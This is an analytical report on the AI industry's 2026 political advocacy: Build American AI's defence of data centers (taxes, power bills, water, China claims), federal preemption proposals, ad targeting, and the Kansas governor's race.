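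In March 2026, for example, officials in Liberty, Missouri, a suburb of Kansas City, approved a Metrobloks data center along with $202.7 million in tax abatements over 25 years, according to KCUR's *Liberty welcomes AI data center with $200 million in tax breaks* (2026). Metrobloks agreed to contribute $28 million over the same period to a local nonprofit, the Liberty Institute for Science and Ethics. The abatement averages $8.1 million a year, about seven times the average contribution of $1.1 million.

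KCUR gives no figure for permanent jobs at the site. If the site had 200, Ecarma's upper limit for a large facility, the abatement minus the contribution would come to about $874,000 per job, or $35,000 per job annually over the 25 years. With 100 jobs, both figures would double.

This calculation may make the deal look worse than it is. If Metrobloks would have gone elsewhere without the abatement, Liberty gave up no tax it could have collected. The city may also gain from taxes that the deal leaves in place and from spending during construction. It is not liable for the $1.4 billion in bonds it approved for the project, because Metrobloks will buy them. However, the jobs alone would be a weak reason to offer a tax break of this size.

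### Local taxes

Property tax is probably the strongest local argument for data centers. A building full of expensive servers has a high taxable value, while its small staff adds few children to the schools and few cars to the roads. In Axios, Baker gave the example of Quincy, Washington, where data centers account for more than half of the local property-tax base.

Quincy shows what is possible, but it may not be typical. It is a small farming town near large hydroelectric dams on the Columbia River, and it began attracting data centers about two decades ago. A few very valuable buildings can dominate the tax base of a town that size, but would make much less difference in a large suburban county. Data centers' share of the tax base also doesn't account for the tax breaks they received.

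The largest of those breaks usually come from the state. Many states exempt data center servers and other equipment from sales tax, and because companies replace servers every few years, they can save money repeatedly. In *Trump and Big Tech's PR Campaign for Data Centers is Too Little*, Ruddock (2026), who works for Free Press, an advocacy group critical of the industry, writes that Georgia stood to lose $2.5 billion in a single fiscal year and puts Virginia's loss at $1.6 billion in the previous year. Tech Policy Press' *Community benefits from a hyperscale data center are a mighty tall order* gives $1.9 billion for Virginia and $1 billion for Texas. The two Virginia figures may cover different years.

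Baker replies that property taxes can outweigh the lost sales taxes. That may be true, but the two taxes often go to different governments. Property tax mainly funds towns, counties and schools, while the state bears most of the cost of a sales-tax exemption. A town like Quincy can therefore gain far more than it loses while taxpayers elsewhere in the state cover part of the lost sales tax. Kansas exempts large data centers from both state and local sales tax for 20 years, according to Hays Post's *Debate about Kansas law incentivizing data center construction charges up governor's race* (2026), so host communities there give up revenue too.

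Critics sometimes blur the same distinction. The AI Now Institute, a research group that wants states to repeal the sales-tax exemptions, argues that the exemptions hurt public schools in particular because property taxes are the largest source of school funding. But a sales-tax exemption does not reduce property tax. Schools would lose money directly from a property-tax abatement. The council in Independence, near Liberty, voted to give the company Nebius a 90% abatement for 20 years on a $6 billion data center. Three residents sued the city, KCUR reported.

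TIP Strategies (2026), an economic development consulting firm, finds that data centers can increase tax revenue as long as state and local officials have not negotiated away the gains to attract them. It also lists Washington, where Quincy is located, among the states reconsidering their incentives.

Companies have also offered voluntary spending. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, wrote in October that the company had spent more than $1 billion over three years in communities with many data centers, according to AP's *Amazon to invest $1B into data center communities amid backlash against rollouts* (2026). That is roughly $330 million a year nationwide, about an eighth of what Georgia alone was due to forgo in one year from the whole industry. A company can also end voluntary spending whenever it likes, which it cannot do with a tax.

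### Electricity bills

The Data Center Coalition claimed in its ads that "across the nation, data centers are paying their own energy costs". Build American AI was more careful, saying that companies *should* pay for what they consume and citing as examples states that it thought were making them do so. To judge either claim, it helps to know how a data center can raise households' energy bills.

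Part of the cost comes through the local utility. When a utility builds a power line or substation, state regulators let it recover the money from customers, usually with a profit and over several decades. They also decide how to divide the cost among households, shops and large industrial users. If they spread the cost of a new line across all customers, households help pay for it even when only the data center needed it.

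Suppose a utility spends $400 million on power lines for a data center and plans to recover $20 million a year from the company for 20 years, leaving interest aside. If the company closes the site after five years, the utility still has $300 million to recover. Unless the company's contract covers that case, other customers will probably have to pay it. The numbers are invented, but regulators worry about this risk when companies ask for far more power than they may end up using.

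Another part of the cost comes through the wholesale market. In some regions, grid operators hold auctions to make sure enough power plants will be available on the days of highest demand. New data centers raise that demand, which raises the auction price for everyone's supply. *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that data center demand in Virginia contributed to an 833% increase in the regional price for 2025–2026.

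FAS does not claim that Virginia's data centers caused the whole increase. The region is PJM, a grid that covers all or part of 13 states, including Ohio but not Kansas or Wisconsin, so the figure applies to only one of the campaign's three states. But it shows how people can pay for data centers in another state.

Special tariffs for very large customers mainly address the cost of lines and other equipment. Ruddock, a critic of the industry, credits Indiana and Ohio with leading the way on these "large load tariffs". They typically require a data center to sign a long contract, pay a minimum amount whether or not it uses the power, and pay a fee if it leaves early. In the invented example, the company would still owe much of the $300 million. These tariffs do much less to limit auction prices, because even a customer that pays its full bill adds to the demand that sets the price for everyone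 else. Preventing that effect on prices requires building new power plants in time.

This is close to the objection from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit that researches utility costs. Its senior energy analyst, Mike Jacobs, told Moore that the Coalition's claim about energy costs was "an easy one to make". He said that in most of the cases that had come before regulators, data centers were not paying to build new power plants, and that some transmission agreements pushed costs onto all consumers. Both sides could be partly right, depending on what "energy costs" includes. A data center can pay for all the electricity it uses while other customers pay for some of the plants and lines needed to supply it.

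The industry replies that when a grid has spare capacity, a big new customer can share the cost of fixed equipment, which makes up much of a household's bill, and lower everyone else's part of it. Ruddock notes that research Amazon commissioned in late 2025 found its data centers were in effect subsidizing residential customers. Amazon's role is a reason for caution, but the mechanism is sound. It works best where capacity is plentiful and worst where demand grows faster than utilities can build. The Coalition's claim that data centers pay their own costs "across the nation" is therefore too broad, and so is the claim that they always raise bills.

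### What the Ratepayer Protection Pledge requires

The industry's main response to concerns about electricity bills was the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which Nathan Leamer, Build American AI's director, had praised. President Trump announced it in the State of the Union address, and executives from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it at the White House on 4 March 2026. Only a month before the signing, according to Ruddock, Energy Secretary Chris Wright had denied any connection between demand from data centers and higher bills.

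The White House's *Data centers pay their way. Ratepayers pay theirs* sets out the five commitments that companies make:

- They build, bring or buy new power supply for their data centers and pay its full cost.
- They pay for all the new lines and grid upgrades that the data centers need.
- They negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay for the power and equipment reserved for them even if they don't use it.
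- They hire locally and set up training programs.
- They work with grid operators and, wherever possible, make their backup generators available in an emergency.

On paper, this covers most of the ways a data center can raise other people's bills. *Local news coverage shows Trump's pledge to electricity ratepayers*, from the liberal watchdog group Media Matters, objected after Trump's speech that generation was only one cause of rising rates. The promise to pay for lines and upgrades addresses part of that objection.

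The pledge does not bind companies to do any of it. Ruddock calls it "nonbinding, unenforceable", and the White House describes companies as "voluntarily" negotiating their rates. A household whose bill goes up has no claim against a company that breaks its promise. The promises become enforceable when a state commission writes them into a tariff or a company signs a contract with its utility, and the federal government has little say over either.

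The White House acknowledges the doubts about enforcement but says the pledge now has support from everyone who sets, pays or charges power prices. More than 300 governors, technology companies, utilities and developers had joined, together covering about 80% of the power delivered to homes and businesses. They include large utilities in all three campaign states, among them AEP Ohio, Evergy in Kansas, and WEC Energy and Alliant in Wisconsin.

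Their support is useful, because a utility that has publicly endorsed the idea may find it harder to argue against it in a rate case. But the promise is still voluntary, and the four groups do not include the state utility commissions, which approve the rates. Georgia Power, which is on the list, had earlier in the year opposed a state bill to make data centers pay for the energy infrastructure built to serve them.

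Supporters see the voluntary approach as an advantage. Hodan Omaar of the think tank ITIF's Center for Data Innovation argued in *The Rate Payer Protection Pledge Is a Pragmatic Path Forward* that it would add supply without slowing construction or "demonizing" data centers. Omaar was responding to Trump's speech, before the companies had signed, and so was judging the idea rather than its results.

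The pledge also has no commitments on water, noise, location or taxes, which are much of what local opponents object to. Its supporters include Nebius, the company with the 90% tax break in Independence, but not Metrobloks, the developer in Liberty.

The commitment that companies pay for their own power protects other customers' bills, but it may make life worse for the data centers' neighbors. A company that needs its own power quickly will often burn natural gas on or near the site, which exposes people nearby to noise and exhaust. Elena Schlossberg, who leads a residents' group in northern Virginia, told Ruddock that the turbines "sound like jet engines when you live next to them". Ruddock adds that xAI, one of the original signatories, had run gas turbines without permits at its data centers in Memphis.

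### Water

Build American AI is not known to have published any detailed claim about water before the campaign. Its announcement promised to protect the environment, but other defenders of data centers made the argument about water. Baker argued in Axios that newer facilities can sharply reduce their use of fresh water with closed-loop cooling and recycled water.

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat. Many older designs remove it by evaporating water in cooling towers, and the operator has to replace the water that evaporates. Evaporating one kilogram of water removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so a site that drew 100 megawatts and shed all its heat this way would lose about 42 kilograms of water a second. That comes to 3.6 million liters a day, or just under a million gallons. A real site would use less on cool days and might need some extra water to flush out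 minerals.

In a closed loop, the same liquid circulates through sealed pipes, picks up heat from the servers and releases it through equipment that works like a car's radiator. The operator fills the system once and tops it up occasionally, so the site uses much less water than it would with evaporative cooling. But the fans and chillers generally need more electricity, especially in hot weather, which adds to demand on the grid, and some power plants consume water too.

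Both sides favor the newer design. Baker says new projects should have to use it. Tech Policy Press lists it among the conditions communities should demand, and adds that installing it would create more work for plumbers and pipefitters. They disagree about whether anyone can hold a developer to it. Ruddock reports that companies including Google and Microsoft often treat their water and energy figures as trade secrets, and that nondisclosure agreements prevent local officials from revealing them.

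So the industry is right that a modern data center need not drain the local water supply, but that doesn't show whether a particular project will. To judge that, a resident needs to know the project's cooling design, its expected water use on the hottest days and whether a permit limits that use. Fortune (2026) found people worried that their wells and aquifers could run dry, and a national ad about closed-loop cooling cannot show whether theirs will.

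### The claim that China stirred up the opposition

In one post, Build American AI wrote that "China-aligned networks helped fuel the campaigns that stalled $23.6 billion" of AI infrastructure in 14 states. In others it called the opposition a "data center panic" and blamed "foreign adversaries".

Ecarma traces the figure to a Fox News report that blamed a fringe left-wing organization in California for holding up the projects with protests, and calls that report dubious. The $23.6 billion appears to be the planned value of projects that stalled in places with such protest campaigns. It does not measure Chinese spending or the share of the delay that the organization caused. The word "helped" leaves that share unspecified, which is a large gap in the argument. If ten members of an outside group join several hundred residents at a hearing and the project fails, the total could include its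 full value even if the project would have failed without them.

The sum is also smaller than it sounds, averaging $1.7 billion per state. The Nebius project in Independence alone is worth $6 billion, and OpenAI's planned site in Wisconsin is worth $15 billion. Two projects of that size would account for most of the sum. Many projects have also failed for ordinary reasons. An Indiana consumer advocate told Fortune that more than a dozen had lost rezoning petitions in that state. According to Futurism, the research firm MacroEdge counted over two dozen blocked or delayed projects in a single month of 2026, compared with 25 in all of 2025.

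Supporting the claim would require evidence that money or instructions came from China, that local campaigns depended on them, and that similar projects without such campaigns went ahead more often. Industry groups showed Axios a different kind of evidence, social media posts from foreign accounts. Besides "Kansas Life", the examples included posts from accounts in South Asia, Africa and Poland, and a sister page called "Indiana Life" with 44,000 followers. An account's foreign location alone does not show whether it is run for a government or to get clicks on a popular subject.

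Some of the posts were also based on real events. An account in Africa described homes near a Meta data center in Georgia that had lost water pressure, and Axios notes that The New York Times had published a similar story. Another post exaggerated a real prediction by the head of the investment firm BlackRock. Foreign accounts can spread a true story further, but removing them would not solve the problem it describes.

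The accusation offended local opponents. Schlossberg told Axios she knew the opposition was "organic" because she talked to people all over the country who wanted help. Tim Donaghy of Greenpeace USA called the charge "lazy and insulting" and said companies always blame outside agitators when they want to avoid legitimate criticism.

What is known about opponents in Kansas and Ohio suggests that they had their own reasons to object and were not acting under foreign influence. In Tonganoxie, Kansas, Rebecca Davis began organizing against a 1,000-acre project after a county commissioner mentioned it in passing at a public meeting, Flatland reported. In Osawatomie, Kansas, city council meetings drew so many people that the council moved them to a school gym. One speaker there asked whether the town should "gamble its future on promises". *How a lifelong Republican came to lead the data center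 battle* (Hsu, 2026) is about Nick Owens, an attorney who leads an effort in Brown County, Ohio, to stop the largest data centers. These few cases cannot rule out foreign influence elsewhere.

The Kansas Policy Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a better argument about China that does not depend on a foreign plot. It argues that demand for computing will not disappear if Kansas refuses to host data centers, and that China benefits if the United States fails to build them. This is a reasonable concern for the country, but a less persuasive reason for one town to accept one project. The institute also says that the investment may move to another state, and China would gain nothing from that.

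### The policy the group proposed, and its three models

Build American AI said that new data centers and power plants "must benefit communities first". According to Axios, advocates were betting that people would look favorably on construction when the industry covered its own costs, generated local tax revenue and gave communities a choice. Many critics could agree that communities should benefit first, and several, including Ruddock and Tech Policy Press, want states to make companies pay their costs in full.

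The group held up Texas, Colorado and Georgia as models but gave a clear reason only for Texas, where it approved of Governor Abbott's approach to costs. The likely reasons for the other two, based on Axios's reporting, are that Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had been "bullish" on data centers and that Georgia offered them tax exemptions.

Georgia's policies fit the group's principles badly. Ruddock reports that in the spring the state's legislature failed to advance the bill that would have made data centers pay for the energy infrastructure they needed, after Georgia Power and the industry opposed it. The state was also giving up $2.5 billion a year through the exemption. A Georgia conservation lobbyist told Ruddock, in effect, that "if the money is there for the build out," the companies should be able to pay their full share of taxes too.

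In Texas, by contrast, Abbott had once called the state "the epicenter of AI development". By August he wanted to restrict data centers in rural communities and take away their tax incentives, after his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, branded Texas the "wild west of data centers", according to Axios. The group praised both Texas and Georgia, even though Georgia was keeping its exemptions, so it is unclear whether "paying their own costs" included paying sales tax.

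The promise to give communities a choice was no more specific. A real choice must include the right to refuse a project, which more than two dozen North Carolina counties and cities had used by passing moratoriums, CityView reported. Residents would also need to learn about a project, including how much power and water it would use, before officials committed to it. Nondisclosure agreements work against that, as did the way Davis found out in Tonganoxie. In the announcement as Axios reported it, Build American AI did not propose ending such agreements or holding a local vote.

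## What the ads said about AI, and to whom

In its earlier ads, which were about AI itself, Build American AI said that the United States had to beat China, that AI would help workers, and that one national set of rules should replace the states' own. These ads are easier to trace than the three-state ones because Transformer and Ecarma found many of them in Google's and Meta's public libraries of political ads. There is much less evidence about who saw them.

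### China and workers

One set of ads that Ecarma describes used the line "America must lead the AI race", and some of them showed American flags. Ads for Build American AI's sign-up drive asked people to help the US AI industry "beat China" and "keep AI innovation and jobs here at home".

The race with China was a useful theme because it could support almost anything the industry wanted, from power lines to chip factories. But it doesn't determine how strict AI rules should be. A voter who fears China's progress might want fewer rules for American companies, or might just as easily want tighter limits on chip exports or government checks on how well companies protect their strongest models from theft.

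The message about workers dates from the group's launch. Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, who lead Leading the Future, told Axios that they would "aggressively highlight the opportunities AI creates for workers and communities". Ecarma says the group's broader aim is to convince Americans that AI will empower workers rather than replace them. That is harder to believe from a network whose main donors include Marc Andreessen, who, according to Ecarma, once described AI workers as preferable to humans.

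A slogan about helping workers is harder to check than a claim about property tax, because AI will probably help some workers and put others out of work, and the slogan doesn't distinguish between them. The group was also arguing against a fear that the industry's predictions had encouraged. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, told Sledge that companies had underestimated how much people disliked AI systems "that say they will automate jobs and maybe kill us all".

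### The argument for one national rule

Build American AI ran an ad in August 2026 that read, "When AI rules vary from state to state, innovation grinds to a halt." Taken literally, this is wrong. California had already passed several laws on AI development by the time the group launched, and the industry kept growing fast enough to set off a national fight over data centers.

A better argument behind the slogan is that an AI model is much the same product in every state, and a developer can't easily release one version in Ohio and another in California. If states set different rules for testing a model or reporting accidents, the developer has to satisfy all of them or follow the strictest everywhere. One large state could then set policy for the whole country, although voters elsewhere had no say. Compliance also takes lawyers, whom a big company can afford but a start-up may not. Vlasto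 also told CNBC that the rules were urgent because it was "still the early innings of the technology".

A single rule would usually come through federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Critics object that Congress could override the state laws without replacing them. Transformer found that Build American AI and its affiliates had never given concrete details of the national standard they wanted. Apart from the privacy policy, the only mention of regulation it could find on the group's website was in a template letter to legislators: "let's clear away unnecessary regulations."

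A person who wanted strict federal regulation could have agreed with some of the ads. One said that "Congress must act now", and another asked viewers to "support President Trump's call for a national standard". Other ads opposed "state-by-state AI rules" more openly, and Transformer considered these closer to the group's real aim.

### Three attempts at preemption

Whether the critics are right about a missing replacement depends on the proposal. Washington produced three important ones between 2025 and the midterms.

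| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | What it offered in their place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban, 2025 | States could not enforce their own AI regulations for a decade | No national standard | Passed the House, failed in the Senate |
| Executive order, 11 December 2025 | Federal lawyers would challenge state laws in court | A request for a national framework that Congress would have to pass | Signed, but could not repeal any state law |
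| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | A three-year freeze on state laws about AI development | Audits of leading AI developers twice a year | Had not become law by the midterms |

The ten-year ban fits the critics' description best. It was part of the House version of President Trump's 2025 budget bill, as Ecarma notes, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Senators had many reasons for their votes, but the margin shows that members of both parties opposed preemption without a replacement.

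Trump then tried to act without Congress. The White House's *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* lists the December order as "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for AI", though the link to it describes its purpose more bluntly as eliminating "state law obstruction". The order set up a Justice Department team to sue states and told officials to draft a bill for Congress. Build American AI applauded the order, Moore reported, even though the framework the order called for would override protections states had already passed.

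An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot cancel a state law by itself, so states kept their laws unless a court struck them down or Congress overrode them. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an unsigned explainer from October 2026, treats a court fight over Colorado's AI law as the test case. So Build American AI could admire Colorado's approach to data centers while supporting an order aimed at laws like the state's AI act.

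The order also told officials not to propose overriding state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. The group's two causes were therefore mostly separate legally. Even if the group had won the national AI standard described in the order, a Kansas county could still have refused to rezone farmland for a data center.

The June 2026 draft is harder for critics to dismiss. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote it. In exchange for the freeze on state laws, it would have made audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind a federal requirement. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that it would also have put existing federal AI programs into law.

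That did not satisfy opponents. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions and consumer advocates objected, and that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". The argument had shifted from whether there would be any replacement to whether twice-yearly audits of a few companies were worth three years without new state protections. A person could reasonably accept that trade for the risks of the most powerful models but refuse it for harms such as discrimination by a hiring program, which the audits might never examine.

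Congress had still not passed preemption by the end of the campaign. In mid-September, Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, and Addicting Info noted in late October that the country had no comprehensive federal AI law. Advocacy groups were organizing against preemption. Common Dreams reported that Demand Progress, a progressive group, had started a website to track Leading the Future's spending and linked that spending to a renewed push to stop states and localities from enforcing AI laws.

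The election gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027, so they would write any national AI rule. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the mix of state laws to survive but think the new Congress could pass a federal standard and supervise the industry more closely. Build American AI might then get the single national rule it advertised for, but one much stricter than its backers intended.

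### Different ads for different people?

Besides the group's patriotic ads, Ecarma found some that denounced Wall Street elitism, although the group is an offshoot of a super PAC funded by venture capitalists. Ecarma also found ads that promoted AI as a route to "a more inclusive economy", with stock photographs of young Black professionals. A web page for the "inclusive" ads used pictures that an image marketplace sold under keywords such as "Corporate, black man and smile".

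The pictures alone can't establish that the group showed ads with flags to conservatives and ads about the "inclusive economy" to Black voters. An advertiser may show several versions to the same people to see which one works, and an ad picturing Black professionals may be meant for white liberals, or for everyone.

The ad libraries could provide better evidence. For each political ad, Meta's library gives ranges for spending and views and breaks down the audience by age, sex and state. Google's shows which ages, sexes and places the advertiser selected. Nobody appears to have published these figures for Build American AI's ads, so there is no good basis for saying they reached mostly men, older people or Ohioans. Meta's breakdown would also need careful reading, because it shows who saw an ad, and that depends on both the advertiser's choices and Meta's software predicting who will respond.

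Some direct evidence that Build American AI sought particular audiences comes from its work with paid influencers. In May 2026, The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) publicized a WIRED investigation by Taylor Lorenz, which reported that Build American AI had used outside vendors to build relationships with "left-of-center" influencers and that the campaign on TikTok and Instagram included ads without disclosure. Approaching influencers because of their politics is much better evidence of an intended audience than using a stock photograph. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against large technology companies, however, and its title overstates who paid, since neither OpenAI nor Palantir is a documented donor.

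The evidence about right-wing influencers is more limited. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* followed shortened links in posts on X and found at least two dozen AI-related campaigns that seemed to run through Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer marketing firm. More than 80 influencers had probably received payment. Only one post disclosed that it was an ad and named Build American AI.

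That single post connects the group to one ad, and is not enough to attribute the rest to it. Many of the campaigns promoted sales of Nvidia chips to China, which fits poorly with a promise to "beat China". Others attacked OpenAI as "woke", which a network that OpenAI's president had helped to fund would be unlikely to pay for. Urban Legend works for many clients, and most of its campaigns are not about AI.

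### Half a million names

Build American AI also presented itself as a popular movement. By early 2026 it claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. The group appears to have built its list mainly through ads that asked people to sign up with their contact details. Transformer found from Google and Meta data that these ads had drawn between 10 million and 12 million views by the beginning of March, at a cost of $500,000 to $600,000.

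Dividing the cost by 500,000 names gives $1.00 to $1.20 per name. The true figure could be lower, because the list had "more than" 500,000 people and Leading the Future's leaders later put it close to a million. A million names from the same ads would have cost 50 to 60 cents each, but the group may have bought more ads in the meantime. The estimate also leaves out staff, design and any recruitment outside Google and Meta, which could make the true figure higher.

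Half a million names from 10 million to 12 million views is one sign-up for every 20 to 24 views. That rate is very high for online advertising, where most people scroll past and only a small share of those who click fill in a form. The ads may have reached unusually willing people, a sizable part of the list may have come from somewhere else, or the list may include duplicate names.

Calling the list "grassroots" is misleading because the word suggests that people organized themselves. Paying a dollar a name is not scandalous, since advocacy groups of all kinds pay to find supporters. Transformer accepted that the list contained plenty of real people, but questioned how many were committed to the group's mission beyond entering their details on a web page. Brad Carson of Public First Action, who had an obvious reason to belittle the list, called it "vaporware". Transformer points out that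 Carson's group also tells a flattering story about itself, that it is fighting "Big Tech", and that Anthropic helps fund that fight.

It is also uncertain how useful the list was in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The three states have about 6% of the US population, so an even spread would put roughly 30,000 of the first 500,000 names there. A few percent of them would be enough to fill many county meetings. But they had signed up to beat China or support a national standard, months before the group asked anyone to defend a data center, and it is unclear how many would have defended one.

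Transformer compares the list to Stand With Crypto, a nonprofit that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created. Stand With Crypto graded candidates on their crypto positions, organized local chapters whose members wrote to and called Congress, and made at least four visits to the Capitol. Most of its members never became effective organizers. The group still helped the industry, because the industry could point to a "crypto voter" and politicians found it harder to treat crypto policy as the concern of a few executives.

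Build American AI seemed set to copy this, but from a weaker position. Cryptocurrency owners can lose money when the rules change. Most people who use AI have no comparable stake in whether the federal government or their state sets the rules, and those who live near a proposed data center may have a strong reason to join the group's opponents.

### The super PACs' ads left AI out

The network's super PACs advertised very differently from its nonprofit. Early in 2026, NBC News reported that ads from both AI networks, Leading the Future's and Public First Action's, had not yet mentioned AI. The ads were for the year's first primaries, in Texas and North Carolina. In June, by which time the two networks had spent more than $37 million, the Los Angeles Times joked in an article carried by ArcaMax that the text of such ads was so generic that AI might have written it.

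Koltai's study for Bellingcat is the broadest of these ads. It analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns that promoted or opposed candidates in the midterms. Koltai took the examples from Google's library of political ads, with searches covering 1 January to 23 October 2026. The study found that ads paid for by the AI industry's leaders "often do not mention AI at all", and that both networks changed their politics to suit the voters.

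Leading the Future funded the anti-MAGA ad in Utah and the pro-MAGA ad in Texas. Public First Action's super PACs did much the same within Texas, where one supported Republican Carlos De La Cruz and another supported Democrat Colin Allred. Their ads, too, could seem supportive or critical of Trump depending on the audience. None of the four ads mentioned AI. Both networks therefore ran ads that avoided the subject, but four ads are too few to show which network did so more often. The study covers online video about candidates, not television spending or Build American AI's issue ads.

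Sledge's sources think the industry stepped back after learning during 2026 how unpopular it had become. That may well explain why the super PACs spent so little on close races in the fall. It does not explain why their ads rarely mentioned AI, because NBC News had already found this in the first primaries, before local opposition to data centers jumped over the summer. The super PACs more likely took this approach from Fairshake, the crypto super PAC their network was modeled on, whose 2024 ads also rarely mentioned crypto. A super PAC needs its candidate to win, and a member of Congress who won on other issues can still vote for light AI rules.

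The exception, at least in scale, was Alex Bores's primary in New York. The two networks together spent $21.3 million on it, out of the $50.7 million they spent on primaries, and it drew far more attention to the industry's spending than the industry wanted.

By CNBC's count, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed won their primaries, one lost and two had yet to face voters. This is weak evidence that the ads worked, because a group can raise its success rate by choosing candidates who are already ahead. But it does show that the super PACs could have a good year without changing anyone's mind about AI. Build American AI had to change minds to succeed, and it could not argue for a national standard or a data center without bringing up AI, a subject that super PACs on both sides preferred to avoid.

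## Kansas: a governor's race and an ally who promised limits

In Kansas, Build American AI's network defended data centers and also backed a candidate for governor. Leading the Future, and later Building the Future, reportedly spent $2.3 million supporting Ty Masterson, the Republican president of the state Senate. He lost by fewer than 8,000 votes to Cindy Holscher, a Democratic state senator who wanted to halt new data centers. Masterson opposed a halt but promised to protect Kansans from the costs, and ads supporting him made a similar promise. Groups that wanted data centers built were therefore helping a candidate who talked about restraining them, though their positions were closer than that suggests.

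### What developers proposed, and who decides

Developers had proposed at least a dozen data centers in Kansas, according to a Kansas Reflector article carried by Salina Post. One of the most disputed was Project Bluestem, a data center and power plant that Cloverleaf Infrastructure wanted to build on 1,100 acres near Tonganoxie. Barber County approved a project affiliated with Google in August.

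In *Data Centers in Kansas*, Hughes, a state official who handles large projects, attributed the surge to better internet connections, high-voltage power lines, technology that opens up smaller markets and a new state tax law. Hughes also listed speculative development, in which a company typically lines up land and power before it has a customer. Some of the proposals may therefore never be built.

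The tax law, Senate Bill 98, gives a 20-year sales-tax exemption to companies that invest at least $250 million in a data center over five years. They must also create 20 jobs within two years, buy power from local utilities for 10 years and commit to conserving water. NetChoice, a technology trade association, requested the bill, which passed the House 85 to 37 and the Senate 26 to 8. Holscher and Masterson both voted for it on 11 April 2025.

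County and city officials control zoning, so they mainly decide whether a particular project goes ahead. The state decides on the tax break, and the Kansas Corporation Commission regulates electricity rates. A governor has no vote on a local rezoning but can sign or veto bills that change the tax law or set statewide limits.

### How the issue entered both primaries

Fellow Republicans were the first to attack Masterson's vote for the tax break. Around the start of July, a political committee affiliated with Philip Sarnecki, a rival for the nomination, began what Sunflower State Journal's *Sarnecki-affiliated PAC launches assault against Masterson* (2026) called the first open attack on Masterson. The committee, Kansas Comeback, had booked or spent about $360,000 on broadcast television. Salina Post (2026) reported that the committee's ad criticized both the data center vote and Masterson's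 part in obtaining an unusual bank charter for a Texas business.

Masterson offered a "Kansas Ratepayer Protection Pledge" in response to public discontent. Its name was almost the same as that of the national pledge technology companies had signed in March. In June, he said that the country should win the AI race "but not at the cost of working families".

On the Democratic side, Holscher made opposition to data centers part of her first television ad, which *Dem Frontrunner Cindy Holscher Goes Up with First Ad* (Cindy for Kansas, 2026) announced on 9 July. She said she had changed her mind after repeatedly hearing about them at about 80 town halls. *The AI data center push has roiled Kansas politics* (Kansas Press Association, 2026), a republished column, partly attributes her primary victory on 4 August to her call for a moratorium. That is a columnist's judgment, but Holscher evidently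 thought the issue would help her, because she then made it a cornerstone of her general election campaign.

### The nominees' positions

Both nominees said that data centers could be good for Kansas under the right conditions, but they disagreed about whether those conditions had to be in place first. Holscher wanted a statewide freeze until the state had stronger protections for water, farmland and household electricity bills. In June, she said of attracting new projects, "We cannot afford to do that at the expense of our people."

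Masterson wanted to keep the tax break and let local officials decide, while adding some protections in law. Salina Post and Gibbs (2026), in *Republican backed by pro-data center group loses tight governor race*, describe these promises:

- Data centers would pay the full cost of their electricity, and the Kansas Corporation Commission would have to confirm this in every utility rate case.
- Developers would have to sign long-term power contracts and pay special rates for very large customers.
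- Data centers would need back-up power that could strengthen the grid in an emergency.
- Masterson would oppose the use of eminent domain, the power to force a sale of private land, to acquire sites for data centers.
- The state would protect its water resources.

Much of this would have put existing safeguards into statute. For example, Senate Bill 98 already barred data centers from a 40% electricity discount available to other large investors. But a statute would have gone further than the national pledge, which no one can enforce. The promises would have limited the costs data centers could pass on to others, but not how many companies could build.

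Masterson accused Holscher of changing her position to follow public opinion: "She was for it before she was against it." In October, Holscher called him a "stooge for big tech" who wanted a data center "in every cornfield". The cornfield claim was an exaggeration, since Masterson had said that data centers did not make sense everywhere.

The candidates said less about rules for AI itself. Masterson spoke of beating China and supported a state law meant to keep Chinese technology out of data centers. Holscher said in September that teachers had told her they were anxious about AI and jobs. Neither nominee appears to have said clearly whether states or the federal government should regulate AI, the question that mattered most to Leading the Future.

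### Who paid for the ads

*AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 16 August 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent $800,000 supporting Masterson, who had just won the Republican primary. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, repeated the network's case for federal rather than state AI rules. Jenkins does not describe the ads, and most of the network's candidate ads elsewhere did not mention AI.

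The NPR analysis in MPR News, however, describes ads that promised restraint. One said a Wisconsin candidate would stop data centers from making energy bills "skyrocket", and in another a Florida candidate vowed to protect families from higher utility rates. The analysis reports that "similar ads" ran in support of Masterson but does not name their sponsor.

Masterson's own campaign or any of several outside groups could have paid for the ads. Former Trump campaign operatives had formed two such groups to promote him, Take Back Kansas and Take Back Kansas Action, according to Washington Examiner's *Trumpworld gets behind Ty Masterson in Kansas governor’s race*. Leading the Future could also have paid for them. We can't say whether the AI industry funded ads against data centers in Kansas until someone matches the ads to a sponsor in AdImpact's records or the television stations' files.

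Even if Leading the Future did pay for the ads, they would have contradicted its network's stated position only slightly. Build American AI also said that companies should cover their own costs. When Building the Future launched, it promised to support candidates whose policies would "preserve water resources, and prevent rate hikes on electricity bills", which is close to what Masterson pledged. A Republican operative told NPR that the most popular answer the party had found was to allow data centers "as long as they pay for their own energy".

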